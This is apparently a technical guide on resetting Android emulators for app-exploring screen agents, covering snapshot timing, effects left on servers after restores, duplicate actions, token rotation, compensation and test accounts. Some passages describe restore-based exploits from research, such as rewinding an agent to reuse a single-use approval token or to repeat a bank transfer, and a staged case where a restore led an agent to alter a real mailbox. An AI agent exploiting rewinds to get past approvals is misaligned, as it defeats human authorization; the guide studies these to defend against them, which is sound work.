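According to Android Developers, any update to the emulator, the system image or the virtual phone's settings invalidates all of that phone's snapshots, and the next start is a cold boot. A cold boot starts the phone as if it had been switched off, so it doesn't bring back the prepared state, and changes from the last trial may still be on the virtual disk. Developers should block updates while an exploration is running. They will eventually need to update, so they should also keep a script that rebuilds the prepared phone and takes a new snapshot.

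Snapshots in Google's emulator are unreliable when the computer draws the phone's screen in software, which is common on rented servers without a graphics card. Cuttlefish supports snapshots only with SwiftShader, a software renderer, so it is the more natural choice for such servers if the app runs on it. Cuttlefish also requires VirtioFS, a way of sharing host folders with the phone, to be off during a snapshot.

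Loading a snapshot also restores its clock. If a phone loads Monday's snapshot on Thursday and then corrects the time, its clock jumps forward three days. Reminders may all go off at once and cover the screen, and logins may have expired. Rawles and colleagues avoid this by setting the phone to 15 October 2023, 15:34 UTC, before every task, so an offline calendar has the same "today" in each trial. Online apps may fail to connect, however, because a server certificate issued after that date appears not to be valid yet. Some rented emulators also don't let the developer set the clock. For tasks that require setting it, *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* used physical Pixel 7 phones instead of its cloud emulators.

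An app restored from memory may also try to use a network connection that the server has since closed. Most apps reconnect, but the first screen may show an error or a loading symbol. If the explorer takes its "before" screenshot too early, it may wrongly conclude that its first tap cleared the error. The adb connection can also fail. If the phone shows as offline, *Device State Snapshots* advises reconnecting or restarting the emulator.

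The previous section recommended running the emulator inside a virtual machine. If the developer saves that machine while the emulator is running, restoring the snapshot can leave adb stuck on an offline phone, according to *How to Run Android in a Sandbox*, a guide from Freestyle, a company that rents out virtual machines. The guide advises completing Android's first boot, stopping the emulator, saving the virtual machine, and starting the emulator afresh in each copy.

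With the saved outer machine, the developer can then skip the long installation but still has to wait for Android to start, which took about a minute in Freestyle's tests. Restoring the outer machine also rolls back any notes stored on it, whereas restoring only the emulator leaves them unchanged.

### What 200 resets cost

Suppose an agent explores one app in 200 trials and needs a reset before each. Wu and colleagues measured a cold start at 78 seconds, so resetting with cold starts would take 200 × 78 = 15,600 seconds, or 4 hours 20 minutes. According to Android Developers, starting from a Quick Boot snapshot is "up to 10 times faster" than a cold boot. At best, each reset would take 7.8 seconds and all 200 would take 26 minutes.

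| Way of resetting | Time per reset | 200 resets |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start, as Wu and colleagues measured it | 78 s | 4 h 20 min |
| Cold start inside a rented virtual machine (Freestyle) | about 60 s | about 3 h 20 min |
| adb restore of settings and app data (*Device State Snapshots*) | 15–45 s | 50 min to 2 h 30 min |
| Quick Boot at Google's best case | 7.8 s | 26 min |
| Emulator snapshot (*Device State Snapshots*) | 3–8 s | 10–27 min |

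These figures come from different computers, so they are only roughly comparable. The faster estimates are plausible, since Google advertised Quick Boot at under six seconds when Eason (2017) announced it. The 78 seconds is a median measured without the processor's virtualization features. Wu and colleagues note that a cold start is usually quicker with them, so the saving on a machine that uses them is probably less than tenfold. But a cold start doesn't reset the apps' data, so a true reset would also need time to wipe the phone and set up the app again.

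Loading can also be much slower than in the table. Android Developers describe saving and loading as memory-intensive, and both slow greatly if the host runs short of memory and moves data to its disk. Loading several emulators at once on a small computer could easily cause this.

Loading snapshots instead of cold-starting the device saves a larger share of the total time when trials are short. Rawles and colleagues' agent needed 3.9 minutes per task in 2024, so 200 trials of that length would take 13 hours. Cold starts would add a third to that, and 26 minutes of snapshot loads would add about 3%. An explorer can avoid some of the remaining delay by loading the snapshot while the model compares the last trial's screenshots, as Planarian does with its own saves.

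## What a restore leaves changed: servers and linked services

The calendar's server, the user's cloud storage and the guest's inbox are on other computers, and the emulator doesn't contact them when it loads a snapshot. The agent's changes there remain when the restored phone reconnects.

### The formula for a restored state

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues give a formula for the situation after a restore. In simplified notation, it reads:

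$$X = (S_K,\; R,\; W_t)$$

- $X$ is the complete situation from which the agent resumes.
- $K$ is the set of parts of the agent's system that the snapshot covers, so it represents the recovery boundary. A part is anything with a state of its own, such as an app's database, the phone's memory or the model's conversation.
- $S_K$ is the state of those parts as the snapshot recorded it.
- $R$ is the state of the parts that the snapshot doesn't cover. Each may be in its current state, an older one, or one that a program rebuilt from another source.
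- $W_t$ is the outside world at $t$, the time of the restore.

Suppose an explorer saves the calendar phone at 9:00, lets the agent work until 9:30, and then loads the snapshot. The phone returns to its 9:00 state, while the explorer's notes on the host correctly stay at 9:30. The server and the guest's inbox also stay at 9:30, so the phone has no record of sending an invitation that the guest has already accepted. Extending $K$ to every part of the agent's own system wouldn't change this, because the outside world has no saved version to restore.

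### The calendar after a restore

The table below describes a run in which the explorer takes a snapshot of the phone with the app signed in and cloud sync off. The agent then performs the five actions from the calendar example in order, and the explorer loads the snapshot.

| Action | What the restore undoes on the phone | Left on the app's server | Left in linked services | Left with other people |
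|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an event | Removes the event | A copy, uploaded when sync came on | | The event, if they share the calendar |
| Invite a contact | Clears the guest list | The invitation and any reply | A new contact, if the app saves guests there | An email, perhaps a calendar entry |
| Delete a duplicate | Brings the event back | A calendar without the event | | A cancellation notice, if the event had guests |
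| Turn on cloud sync | Turns sync off and removes the stored login | A copy of every event | The app's permission to use the cloud account | |
| Start a free trial | Locks the paid features | The account's trial status | | |

The restore undoes the effects of all five actions on the phone but not elsewhere. It also hides some of the evidence. For example, the phone shows the free version of the app again, while the payment provider still has a subscription with a renewal date.

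The permission in the cloud account is also easy to miss. The restored phone no longer has the matching login, so when another trial turns sync on, the app requests access again. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem with cloud credentials. An agent requests a credential, fails before recording it, and requests another after the restore. The agent then manages the second credential, while the first remains active and untracked.

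### How syncing can reverse a restore

If sync was already on when the explorer saved the snapshot, the restored calendar may last only until the app next syncs. Google's *Synchronize resources efficiently* describes how an app keeps its copy of a Google calendar current:

1. The app downloads the whole calendar once. The server also sends a sync token, a code that marks how recent the app's copy is.
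2. Later, the app sends the token back. The server returns every event that has changed since then, including deleted events, so that the app can remove them.
3. The server's response ends with a new token, which the app stores for the next sync.

Suppose the snapshot contains token T1. The agent deletes the duplicate and adds an event named Test, and the app uploads both changes. Loading the snapshot brings back the duplicate on the phone, removes Test and restores T1. At the next sync the app sends T1, and the server returns the two changes made since the snapshot. The app applies them, and the phone again shows the calendar as the agent left it. This is the intended behavior, since syncing is meant to make the phone match the server.

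If an app instead uploads any event that the server lacks, the restored duplicate returns to the server as a new event. This reverses the agent's deletion, but it would also bring back any event that a colleague deleted in the meantime.

A server can also refuse an old token, for example because the token has expired or someone changed the calendar's access permissions. Google's server then returns error 410, and the app has to erase its stored events and download the calendar again.

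A snapshot can contain a change that the app hasn't uploaded yet. If an invitation is waiting in the app's queue when the explorer saves the snapshot, every load puts it back in the queue. Two hundred trials could send it 200 times, unless the server detects the repeats. The explorer should therefore let the app finish syncing before saving.

Letting the app sync again after each snapshot load, before the trial begins, helps keep the explorer's notes accurate. The exploration loop copies the app's database before and after each trial and compares the two copies. If changes left on the server by the last trial reach the app between the copies, the explorer attributes them to the wrong action. For example, it might note that opening the month view deletes an event, when the event was deleted in the previous trial.

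### Five types of failure, and how often they occur

Wu and colleagues identify five ways in which a correctly loaded snapshot can still cause trouble:

1. Incomplete internal state coverage: the snapshot leaves out something in the agent's own system that the next steps depend on.
2. Inconsistent checkpoint state: the snapshot combines parts from different moments, such as a passing test result from after a repair and the files from before it.
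3. External state mismatch: the restored state depends on a fact about the outside world that has since changed, such as which mailbox a service has open. In one staged attack, this put a forwarding rule on a real mailbox.
4. Unbound nondeterministic replay: the agent repeats a step and gets a different result, but an approval or check from the first attempt still applies.
5. Unrecorded external effects: the restore erases the agent's record of something it did outside, so the agent may do it again or lose track of it.

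To measure how common these failures are, they ran 347 tasks from two agent benchmarks on each of five systems, for 1,735 runs in total. In each run they restored one randomly chosen saved state with the system's own method and checked for each failure. LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent program's progress, Hermes and Cline save project files, and E2B saves the files and memory of an entire isolated cloud machine. The table gives the number of runs with each failure, out of 347 per system.

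| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent state | External mismatch | Different replay | Unrecorded effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |

E2B is the closest to an emulator snapshot. None of its snapshots were incomplete or inconsistent, which is good evidence for saving the whole machine rather than selected parts. But in 55 of its runs (16%), the restored state no longer matched the outside world, so a whole-machine snapshot doesn't solve that problem.

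E2B's single unrecorded effect is little reassurance about exploring apps. Wu and colleagues attribute the low numbers in that column to the tasks, most of which involved local files, databases or simulated environments. An agent exploring a calendar or messaging app will send and share things much more often.

The replay figures matter less for exploration than they seem to, because an explorer loads a snapshot to try something different. A different result becomes a problem when permission carries over from before the restore. For example, a user might approve one invitation, and the agent might send a different one after the restore.

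### Repeated actions

If a snapshot was taken before an invitation was sent, every trial that repeats that step sends another invitation, so the guest may receive ten emails from ten trials. The explorer can prevent this by saving a second snapshot just after the invitation and starting the follow-up trials from there.

Crashes can cause unplanned repeats. The exploration loop writes its notes at the end of a trial, so if it crashes after sending the invitation but before writing the note, it has no record that the invitation went out. Wu and colleagues tested whether changing the order would help, using 96 short workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They forced a failure between taking the action and saving progress. When the agent acted first and saved afterwards, recovery failed in 90 workflows, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved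 first, recovery failed in 93, because the agent skipped an action it had never taken.

These rates show that reordering the steps doesn't solve the problem, though they don't measure how often such crashes happen, since the failure was deliberate. An explorer can do better by writing to the host twice, once before the tap ("about to send the invitation") and once after it. If only the first line exists after a crash, someone needs to check the server before the agent continues.

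Many services avoid acting twice on the same request by using an idempotency key, a unique code sent with the request. If a second request arrives with the same code, the server returns the first result instead of acting again. This assumes that the sender reuses the code when it retries, as ordinary programs do. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how language models break that assumption. In its example, an agent makes up a code and transfers $500 to Bob. Bob controls a service that confirms receipts, and its malformed reply crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to the moment before the transfer, the agent makes up a new code, and the bank pays Bob another $500.

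In one experiment, the coding agent Claude Code ran the model Qwen3-32B and used its built-in restore feature. All 10 runs with a restore duplicated a bank transfer, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The experiment was small, used one model and a simulated bank, and restored the agent's conversation rather than a whole machine.

Repeats also have causes other than different wording. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five agent frameworks, using no language model in the main experiments. After a crash, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as finished. CrewAI also repeated completed steps, although its documentation says that resuming doesn't repeat them. When several processes resumed the same pending approval at once, the approved action ran once for each process in 36 of 40 test settings, and nearly as many times in the other four. Software that always sends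 identical requests would avoid the problem that Zheng and colleagues found only if the service also checks for duplicates.

With a screen agent, the app usually creates the code that identifies each request, so the outcome depends on when the app creates it. If the calendar app creates the code when the invitation form opens, and the snapshot includes the open form, every restored phone sends the same code and the server can ignore the repeats. If the app creates it when the agent taps "Send", each trial sends a new code. Some servers might compare the content of requests instead, but they would miss a repeat if the agent typed "Team lunch" the first time and "Lunch with the team" the second.

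### Expired logins and single-use tokens

Many apps keep users signed in through OAuth, a standard in which the app sends a short-lived access token with each request and uses a refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires. In January 2025 the IETF, an internet standards body, issued security rules for OAuth. They require servers to detect stolen refresh tokens for apps that can't keep a secret of their own, which includes most phone apps. One permitted method is rotation, in which the server replaces the refresh token each time the app uses it.

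Rotation conflicts with snapshots. Suppose that access tokens last an hour, each trial takes four minutes, and the explorer has just saved a snapshot containing a new access token and refresh token R1:

1. The first 15 trials fit within the hour, so the app doesn't need to refresh anything.
2. When the 16th trial starts, the access token has expired. The app sends R1, and the server returns a new access token and refresh token R2. R1 is no longer valid.
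3. The explorer loads the snapshot for the 17th trial, which puts R1 back on the phone.
4. The app sends R1 again. The server would see the same pattern if a thief had copied the token, and it can't tell who is the rightful user, so it revokes R2 as well.
5. The app asks the user to log in, and it will do so in every later trial from this snapshot.

The explorer needs to log in again and save a new snapshot, and the same problem will recur an hour later. Running two emulators from copies of one snapshot causes the same conflict, because both hold the refresh token R1 and the second to refresh sends a token that the first has already used. The IETF also permits servers to bind the refresh token to a cryptographic key held by the app. A restored emulator should then be able to keep using the token, provided the snapshot contains the key.

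The IETF also allows servers to revoke refresh tokens after a logout or a password change. If an explorer taps "Log out" in one trial, the phone may look signed in after the next snapshot load and then fail to authenticate at the first request. An explorer should therefore leave "Log out" and "Change password" until the end.

A restore can also bring back a single-use token that has already been used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, uses it, and then rewinds the agent to the moment before the deletion. The agent has the approval token again and no memory of using it, so the employee directs it to delete another customer's data. In their tests, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded when the simulated server checked only the token's signature, but the server rejected reused tokens when it kept a list of those already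 used.

An agent exploring an app might use a single-use discount code or invitation link, then restore the snapshot and try again. If the server has recorded the first use, the second trial shows an error, and the agent may wrongly note that the button doesn't work.

### Trials that share one account

Emulators that run side by side from the same snapshot have separate storage, but they may be signed in to the same account, in which case what one agent creates appears on the other's phone. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe one attempt that reserves a meeting room and another that sends invitations naming it. When the first attempt is abandoned, its software cancels the reservation, leaving the guests with invitations to a room that is no longer booked.

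In the calendar app, one agent could create a test event, and another agent exploring invitations could pick that event and invite a contact. Loading the first emulator's snapshot wouldn't undo the invitation or remove the event from the server, so the two agents' trials can become harder to separate with each restore.

### Compensating actions

Compensating actions can repair some of what a restore leaves changed. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an interface for supervising screen agents. TaskVM is built on the principle that "a checkpoint is not time travel". It marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and its rollback dialog flags effects that it can't compensate for automatically.

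The TaskVM paper opens with an example in which an agent postpones a project briefing by a day, which requires changing a calendar entry and a team announcement. The agent could move the entry back, but if colleagues have read the announcement, it can only post a correction. In a study with 37 participants, people reported more control over recovery and more trust with TaskVM than with a chat interface. Both interfaces replayed the same agent runs, so the study measured how users felt about recovery rather than how often it worked.

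Compensating for the calendar trials would take several steps. The agent can delete the test event and cancel the invitation, but the cancellation sends the guest a second email. It can re-create the deleted duplicate, but the server may treat it as a new event without the old guests' replies. To undo cloud sync, the agent has to delete the uploaded copy and then withdraw the app's permission, often in the cloud account's settings rather than in the calendar app.

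The agent should do all this before the explorer loads the snapshot, because the restored phone may no longer show what the agent created. The app also needs time to upload the corrections first, or the restore will erase them.

Compensation can fail like any other operation. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation has its own permissions and dependencies, and that an error message doesn't prove that the original request had no effect. Suppose the app shows an error after the agent taps "Invite". If the agent responds by cancelling the newest invitation, it may cancel one that the user sent. Trofimov and Novikov call this an orphaned compensation and recommend finding out what happened before compensating. They argue that if the service offers no way to check, no software can both settle an uncertain request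 and guarantee a correct result.

Compensation cannot undo other people's reactions. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, a supplier acts on an offer that an agent later withdraws. Likewise, a guest who moved a dentist's appointment to attend a test meeting won't get the old slot back when the agent cancels the meeting.

Guo and colleagues automated compensation in Planarian, the system that saves files and running programs in a container. It sends the agent's requests to an outside service through a proxy, which works as follows for a database:

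1. The proxy checks whether it will be able to reverse the request, and refuses the request if not.
2. It saves a copy of the rows that the request will change or delete.
3. It runs the request and records the keys of the affected rows, including new ones. The database performs steps 2 and 3 as a single transaction, so either all of it takes effect or none does.
4. It adds the compensating action to a log.
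5. On a rollback, it works backwards through the log to the saved state, restoring the old rows and deleting the added ones.

The proxy should undo changes in reverse order because later changes can depend on earlier ones. If the agent creates a calendar and then an event in it, the proxy should remove the event first.

In a test with 50 database tasks, Planarian and its local snapshots added 3% to the total time. Each request took 1.3 times as long, but requests made up little of the total.

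The prototype's proxy works only with SQL databases. A phone app's user normally can't access the server's database directly, so the method mainly suits developers exploring their own apps. It also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent works with, which rules out a shared calendar. The proxy refuses requests it can't reverse, and this limits what an agent can learn because those are often the requests whose effects are unknown.

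### Holding requests back

Software can also delay outgoing requests until someone decides to keep the trial, and discard them otherwise. Wang and Zheng propose this as an extension to BranchFS, their file system for parallel attempts, but they haven't built it. They cite Speculator, an earlier system that did something similar for files shared over a network.

Holding requests back suits an agent looking for one working solution, because it can release the successful attempt's requests at the end. An exploring agent discards every attempt, so its requests would never go out. It could learn that tapping "Invite" opens a form and that "Send" closes it, but not what the server replies or whether the guest's answer appears in the event. Trofimov and Novikov make the same point about negotiation, where an agent can't learn the other side's reaction without sending an offer.

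Some services offer a safe preview. Trofimov and Novikov mention quotes, which give a price without placing an order, and holds that expire. An agent exploring a booking app could go as far as the quote, but it wouldn't see the confirmation screen.

### Keeping a record of what has already happened

An idempotency key can prevent repeated requests after a restore if the program stores the key outside the snapshot and attaches it again when it retries. The service must also support such keys, and agents often can't tell whether it does. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools in the public registry of the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for agents to call outside services. The protocol lets a tool's provider declare that repeating a call is safe, but this declaration doesn't include a key. About a quarter of the tools declared nothing about their effects.

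Zheng and colleagues propose a fix called ACRFence that wouldn't rely on keys. A program between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details such as request codes and dates. If the new call meant the same as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the earlier response without repeating the action. If it differed in substance, for example by having a different recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch. They haven't implemented ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or that an attacker could fool it.

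*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes software that relies on a record the agent can't alter. In its example, a school approves the purchase of one laptop, and the agent authorizes payment to one supplier. The agent then returns to a state saved before the approval so it can compare another supplier. The record still contains both decisions, so the software reuses the approval and doesn't let the agent pay the second supplier as well. Before a restore takes effect, a checker either finds every safe way to continue or proves that there is none. The proofs are computer-checked, but they assume that every tool call passes through the trusted software and that the software knows which action each call refers to.

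That assumption is hard to meet with a screen agent. The program that relays the agent's actions receives only the coordinates of a tap, so it would have to infer from the screen that the tap will, for example, invite a guest. Often the agent is exploring the app to find out what such a tap does.

### Services that can branch

The most complete remedy is for the service to give each trial a separate copy of its data. Planarian can use Neon, which branches PostgreSQL databases, or Dolt, which supports branching and merging like version control for code. With these, each copy of the agent's container can have its own copy of the remote data. When a service supports only compensation, Planarian blocks the copied container from using it, because one trial's repairs could damage another trial's work.

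*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services in general should support agents in this way. A service would accept an identifier for the agent's task, pass it on to any other services it calls, and be able to reverse everything done under that identifier. It would also offer low-overhead branches and show any conflicts when someone merges them. Ordinary consumer apps don't offer this support.

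Only the owner of a service can add such features, so they would help a calendar company exploring its own app long before they helped a user. Besides copying the database, the company would have to stop the server from sending emails from the copy, or a test invitation would reach a real guest.

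## Test accounts in place of the user's own

If the agent signs in to the calendar app with a disposable test account, the server still keeps every change after a restore, but the changes are in a calendar that nobody needs. The agent can delete the duplicate event, turn on sync and use up the free trial without changing the user's own calendar.

With two test accounts, the agent can also learn things it couldn't if software held back its requests. It can invite the second account to an event, accept the invitation from that account, and see the reply appear in the event. The developer can sign in to either account from another computer and see what the server recorded.

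### Kinds of test account

The simplest option is an ordinary consumer account that someone creates for trials. It gives the agent the same app the user has, except that the account has no history, which can mislead the agent. The agent can also use it to write to, follow and review anyone a paying customer could. Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, tells developers outside Slack's developer program that they can use a regular workspace they create themselves as a sandbox.

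Some services offer accounts meant only for testing. Facebook's *Test Users* describes simulated accounts for developers whose apps let people log in with Facebook. A test user can interact only with other test users of the same app and with people who have an administrator, developer or tester role on it, and nobody else can see its posts. These limits confine an agent very well, but the accounts suit few agents that explore apps. Facebook permits test users only for testing the developer's own app, and they can comment only on posts published through that app, so an agent can't use one to learn the Facebook app on a user's behalf.

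A developer workspace gives the agent more to do. According to Slack's *Developer sandboxes*, a sandbox has no connection to a company's other workspaces and can share channels only with other sandboxes. A template can fill it with seven fake users, seven channels and some conversations. Microsoft offers something similar for its office software, with 16 fictitious employees who have mailboxes and calendar events. This suits the calendar example because the agent can invite a fictitious colleague and then sign in as that colleague to answer.

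Organizations can also get a copy of their production workspace, where they do their real work. Oracle's *NetSuite Sandbox* describes such a copy for NetSuite, a system for running a company's accounts, orders and customer records. The copy has the same setup, data and customizations as the original, and an agent can enter transactions or delete records in it without changing the production account.

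A copy of a company's production account is the most realistic test account, but it isn't disposable in the strict sense because it contains real people's data. Customer records can therefore reach the agent's model and appear in the saved screenshots. Oracle's *Features Available for Full Testing in Sandbox Accounts* notes that even security-sensitive fields on a company's custom records show the same values as in production. A company that wouldn't let the agent read its customer list shouldn't let it explore the copy either.

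| Kind | Example | Whom a trial can reach | How to start over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer account | A new calendar account | Anyone a customer could reach | Clean up by hand, or create another account |
| Test user | Facebook | Other test users and the app's own team | Delete it and create another, when Facebook allows that |
| Developer workspace | Slack | Members of the sandbox and of linked sandboxes | Delete it and set up another |
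| Copy of a production workspace | NetSuite | Customers and staff whose addresses came with the copy, depending on the email settings | Refresh the copy from production |

### How MAS-Bench sets up its accounts

The phone-agent test *MAS-Bench* combines emulator snapshots with ordinary consumer accounts. Its researchers prepared the phone as follows:

1. They created a virtual Pixel 7 with Android 15 and installed 11 apps, including Amazon, YouTube, Gmail and Booking.com.
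2. They granted the permissions the apps needed and signed in to dedicated test accounts.
3. They saved one snapshot of the whole phone, which the emulator loads after each task.

For tasks that involve email, the researchers set up more test accounts that reply automatically. They conclude that actions such as filling a cart or sending an email affect only the test accounts and "never impact real users or production systems".

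The main benefit of a test account is that no real shopper finds a strange item in their cart. But Amazon's production servers store a signed-in customer's cart, so an item added in one task is still there after the emulator loads the snapshot and the app reconnects. About 37% of the single-app tasks extend an earlier task with extra requirements, so the next task may well involve the same product. The benchmark uses a language model to judge success from a description of the agent's actions and the final screenshot, so a leftover item could make a failed attempt look successful.

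After the restore, a sent email is still in the sender's Sent folder and the recipient's inbox. The automatic reply may arrive after the next task has begun, so the agent finds an answer to an email it has no record of writing. No real person reads these messages, provided the agent typed the address it was given. But the accidental changes in MobileGym's tests show that agents make comparable mistakes on assigned tasks, and an exploring agent chooses its own recipients. The claim about real users is therefore reasonable for MAS-Bench's fixed tasks but too strong for exploration with the same setup.

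*MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, limits leftover account data by favoring apps whose main functions work without a login. A snapshot then resets nearly everything, so nobody has to clear favorites and search histories by hand. However, the agent never sees the parts of these apps that need an account.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the logins in *MobileBench-OL*, which has 1,080 tasks across 80 Chinese apps on real phones. A reliable agent cleans up by carrying out inverse tasks, such as emptying a shopping cart or turning off a display mode that the tested agent turned on. The instructions for each inverse task specify even the shape and position of the buttons. After every round, the cleanup agent runs 255 of these tasks and succeeds in more than 90%, so as many as 25 changes could remain.

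Some actions have no inverse. For example, after an account's daily check-in, the message "Signed in today" replaces the check-in button. *MobileBench-OL* counts either the button or the message as success, which is fair when scoring an agent, but an explorer that sees only the message never learns what the button does. Inverse tasks, like AndroidWorld's cleanup code, help an explorer only with leftovers it has already identified, such as a cart it knows it filled.

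### What still reaches real people

The most obvious problem is that the agent may message real people. If it makes up an address to complete an invitation form, that address may belong to somebody. The developer should fill the phone's address book with other test accounts, so that the app suggests only those. If a form needs an address but no reply, an address ending in `.invalid` is safe, because internet standards reserve that ending and it never leads to a real mailbox.

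Public posts reach real people even when they come from a test account. If an agent follows GUI-explorer's sample goal of commenting under a video, the video's creator gets that comment. A restaurant review from a test account changes the restaurant's rating, and a test reservation takes a table that someone else may have wanted. The agent can practise commenting on a private video uploaded by a second test account. Reviews and reservations usually have no private version, so the developer should stop the agent before it submits them.

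If someone copies the user's address book into the emulator to make the trial more realistic, an app with access to contacts gets real people's numbers. The app may upload them to its server, where restoring a snapshot can't remove them, and may then suggest the test account to those people as a friend.

The phone number used to create the account can cause similar trouble. Microsoft advises developers to protect their sandbox login with the phone and email address they used during setup, which can then also be used to recover the account. If these belong to the user, the test account's security codes arrive on the user's phone. Some messaging apps allow a number on only one main phone at a time, so registering the user's number in the emulator can sign the user out on their real phone.

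Single sign-on lets people use one account, such as a Google account, to log in to many services. If the user's Google account is on the virtual phone, an agent that taps "Continue with Google" creates a profile under the user's real identity, and the next screen may offer to give the app access to the user's contacts or files. A test account therefore needs its own email address and sign-on account, with no real sign-on account on the same device.

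The agent's activity also feeds into recommendation systems. MAS-Bench uses dedicated accounts partly to keep recommendations fairly stable, but each search or video played can shift them. Plays and likes also count toward totals that other users see. A single agent has little effect on these totals, but hundreds of parallel trials could distort them for a small shop or a new video.

Copies of production workspaces pose a particular risk because they contain real email addresses. NetSuite's administrators choose where a sandbox's email goes, and Oracle's *Sandbox and Release Preview Email Preferences* recommends sending it all to addresses they specify. If they send it to the logged-in user instead, order notices from the web store still go to the shopper, so an agent that places an order in the copy could send a real customer a notice for an order that doesn't exist. Password-reset messages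 go to the owner of the address under any setting.

According to *Actions after sandbox creation and refresh*, a guide to the personnel system Sage People, creating a copy scrambles its users' email addresses but leaves some automated emails to outside contacts unchanged. Adobe's *Enable delivery of emails from the Preview Sandbox environment* describes an option in each user's profile to receive email from the test environment of Workfront, its project management software. Adobe's design is better for exploration because users have to ask for the email before they get it. Before letting an agent into any product, the developer should trigger one email from a record with a harmless address and see where it arrives.

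### A forwarding rule in the wrong mailbox

An agent can also mistake the real account for the test account. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues gave the coding agent Cline a mailbox migration to carry out on a mail service that they controlled. There was a disposable mailbox for trying changes and a second mailbox, playing the part of a real one, that the agent was only supposed to read. In each session the service treated one mailbox as active and applied any new forwarding rule to it. The failure went like this:

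1. The agent selected the test mailbox and wrote down the forwarding rule it was about to add. Cline saved a checkpoint.
2. The agent added the rule, and it went to the test mailbox as intended.
3. The agent selected the real mailbox for a compatibility check. It changed no settings there, but the real mailbox was now the active one.
4. The check ended in an error, and the user restored Cline's task history to the checkpoint. The mail service stayed as it was.
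5. According to the restored history, the test mailbox was active and the rule was still missing. The agent added the rule again, and the service put it on the real mailbox, whose incoming mail it then forwarded.

Wu and colleagues deliberately caused the error in step 4, but an ordinary network failure at that moment would have had the same result. The agent had permission for everything it tried to do, and just looking at the real mailbox was enough to make the later change dangerous.

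Whether an emulator snapshot would have prevented this depends on where the app stores the selected account. Loading the snapshot returns an email app to the test mailbox if the app stores the selection in its own settings, but it doesn't reset a website that stores the selection in the server's session record.

Wu and colleagues recommend using exact names in saved state instead of expressions such as "current". That is sensible but wouldn't have been enough here, because the restored history already included the test mailbox's name, and the command to add a rule didn't accept a mailbox name.

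The more reliable remedy is to keep the two accounts on separate machines, each with its own login. If the agent's virtual phone has never held the real account's password or session, the agent can't reach that account through a menu or a forgotten selection. When the developer wants to compare something with the real account, a person can look it up on another device.

Company logins need special care because one person may have access to both the production and sandbox environments. Oracle's *The Sandbox Account* explains that NetSuite lists a person's production and sandbox roles on one page, with a label to tell them apart. The agent should use a login that has only the sandbox role, so it can't choose a production role.

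As a backstop, the program that relays the agent's taps can check the account before each change:

1. It reads the account name or address on the screen, or opens the profile page to find it.
2. It compares this with the test account's name, which it keeps on the host, outside any snapshot.
3. If the names differ or it can't find one, it blocks the tap and alerts a person.

During exploration, the program should check which account is signed in before every tap except plain navigation such as Back. Opening the profile page each time would be slow, but many apps show the account's name or picture in a corner of the main screens, so it helps to give the test account an unmistakable name and picture. The check also catches mix-ups unrelated to restoring. In *How to create a testing account for meta api development*, a post on Facebook's developer forum, Rahul reported that an attempt to create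 a test account led straight into the main account. This is a single unconfirmed report, but it is easy to believe because browsers and apps can remember earlier logins.

### Getting enough accounts

Many services ask for a phone number when someone creates an account. Microsoft's developer sandbox used to require a mobile number, reject internet telephone numbers, and allow one developer account per number. It now requires a billing account instead, though the sandbox is free. Requirements like these are manageable for one agent but not for a fleet. Fifty emulators with separate accounts would need 50 phone numbers on a service that accepts each number only once, and emulators that share an account interfere with one another's trials.

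The billing account also creates a new risk, because since July 2026 people have been able to buy paid licenses from inside the ready-made sandboxes that Microsoft issues to eligible enterprise customers. Microsoft's instructions for buying them require the sandbox's global administrator login, so the agent should sign in as one of the fictitious employees and never as the administrator.

Verification can also interrupt an exploration that has already started. Slack's sandboxes offer login by a single-use code sent to a work email address. If the login in a snapshot expires, the explorer has to wait until someone supplies a new code. By one developer's account, in a reply to Ackey's forum question *Unable to create test users for app review*, Facebook's reviewers couldn't get past a verification code for the test account and rejected the app, and the developer lost more than half a month.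 The inbox or phone that receives the codes should belong to the test setup, and the person running the exploration needs access to it.

### Terms and bans

Many services limit people to one account or prohibit automated use, and an exploring agent may break both rules. Adweek's *Facebook Implements New API-Controlled Test User System for App Developers* reported, when Facebook introduced its automated test users, that developers had been creating fake accounts by hand in violation of the terms of service. Developers should read a service's terms before creating accounts and, if the terms rule out the plan, look for an official test environment or ask for permission.

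After a violation, the account usually stops working. Facebook exempts its test users from spam and fake-account detection so that it won't disable them, but ordinary accounts have no such protection. An explorer taps quickly and repeats the same searches and posts across trials, which resembles spam. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) lists risk-control challenges and CAPTCHAs among the conditions that make phone agents fail on real services.

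If a service bans the test account during an exploration, the agent's notes can become wrong. Every later trial starts from a snapshot whose login no longer works, so the agent may record, for example, that the calendar's plus button opens a login page. After loading each snapshot, the explorer should check that the account can still reach the server, and stop if it can't. The service may also link accounts that share a phone number, payment card or internet address, and ban the user's own account too. Keeping the user's details out of the test account lowers that risk, but an explorer running on the user's home connection still shares the user's internet address.

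### Expiry and reuse

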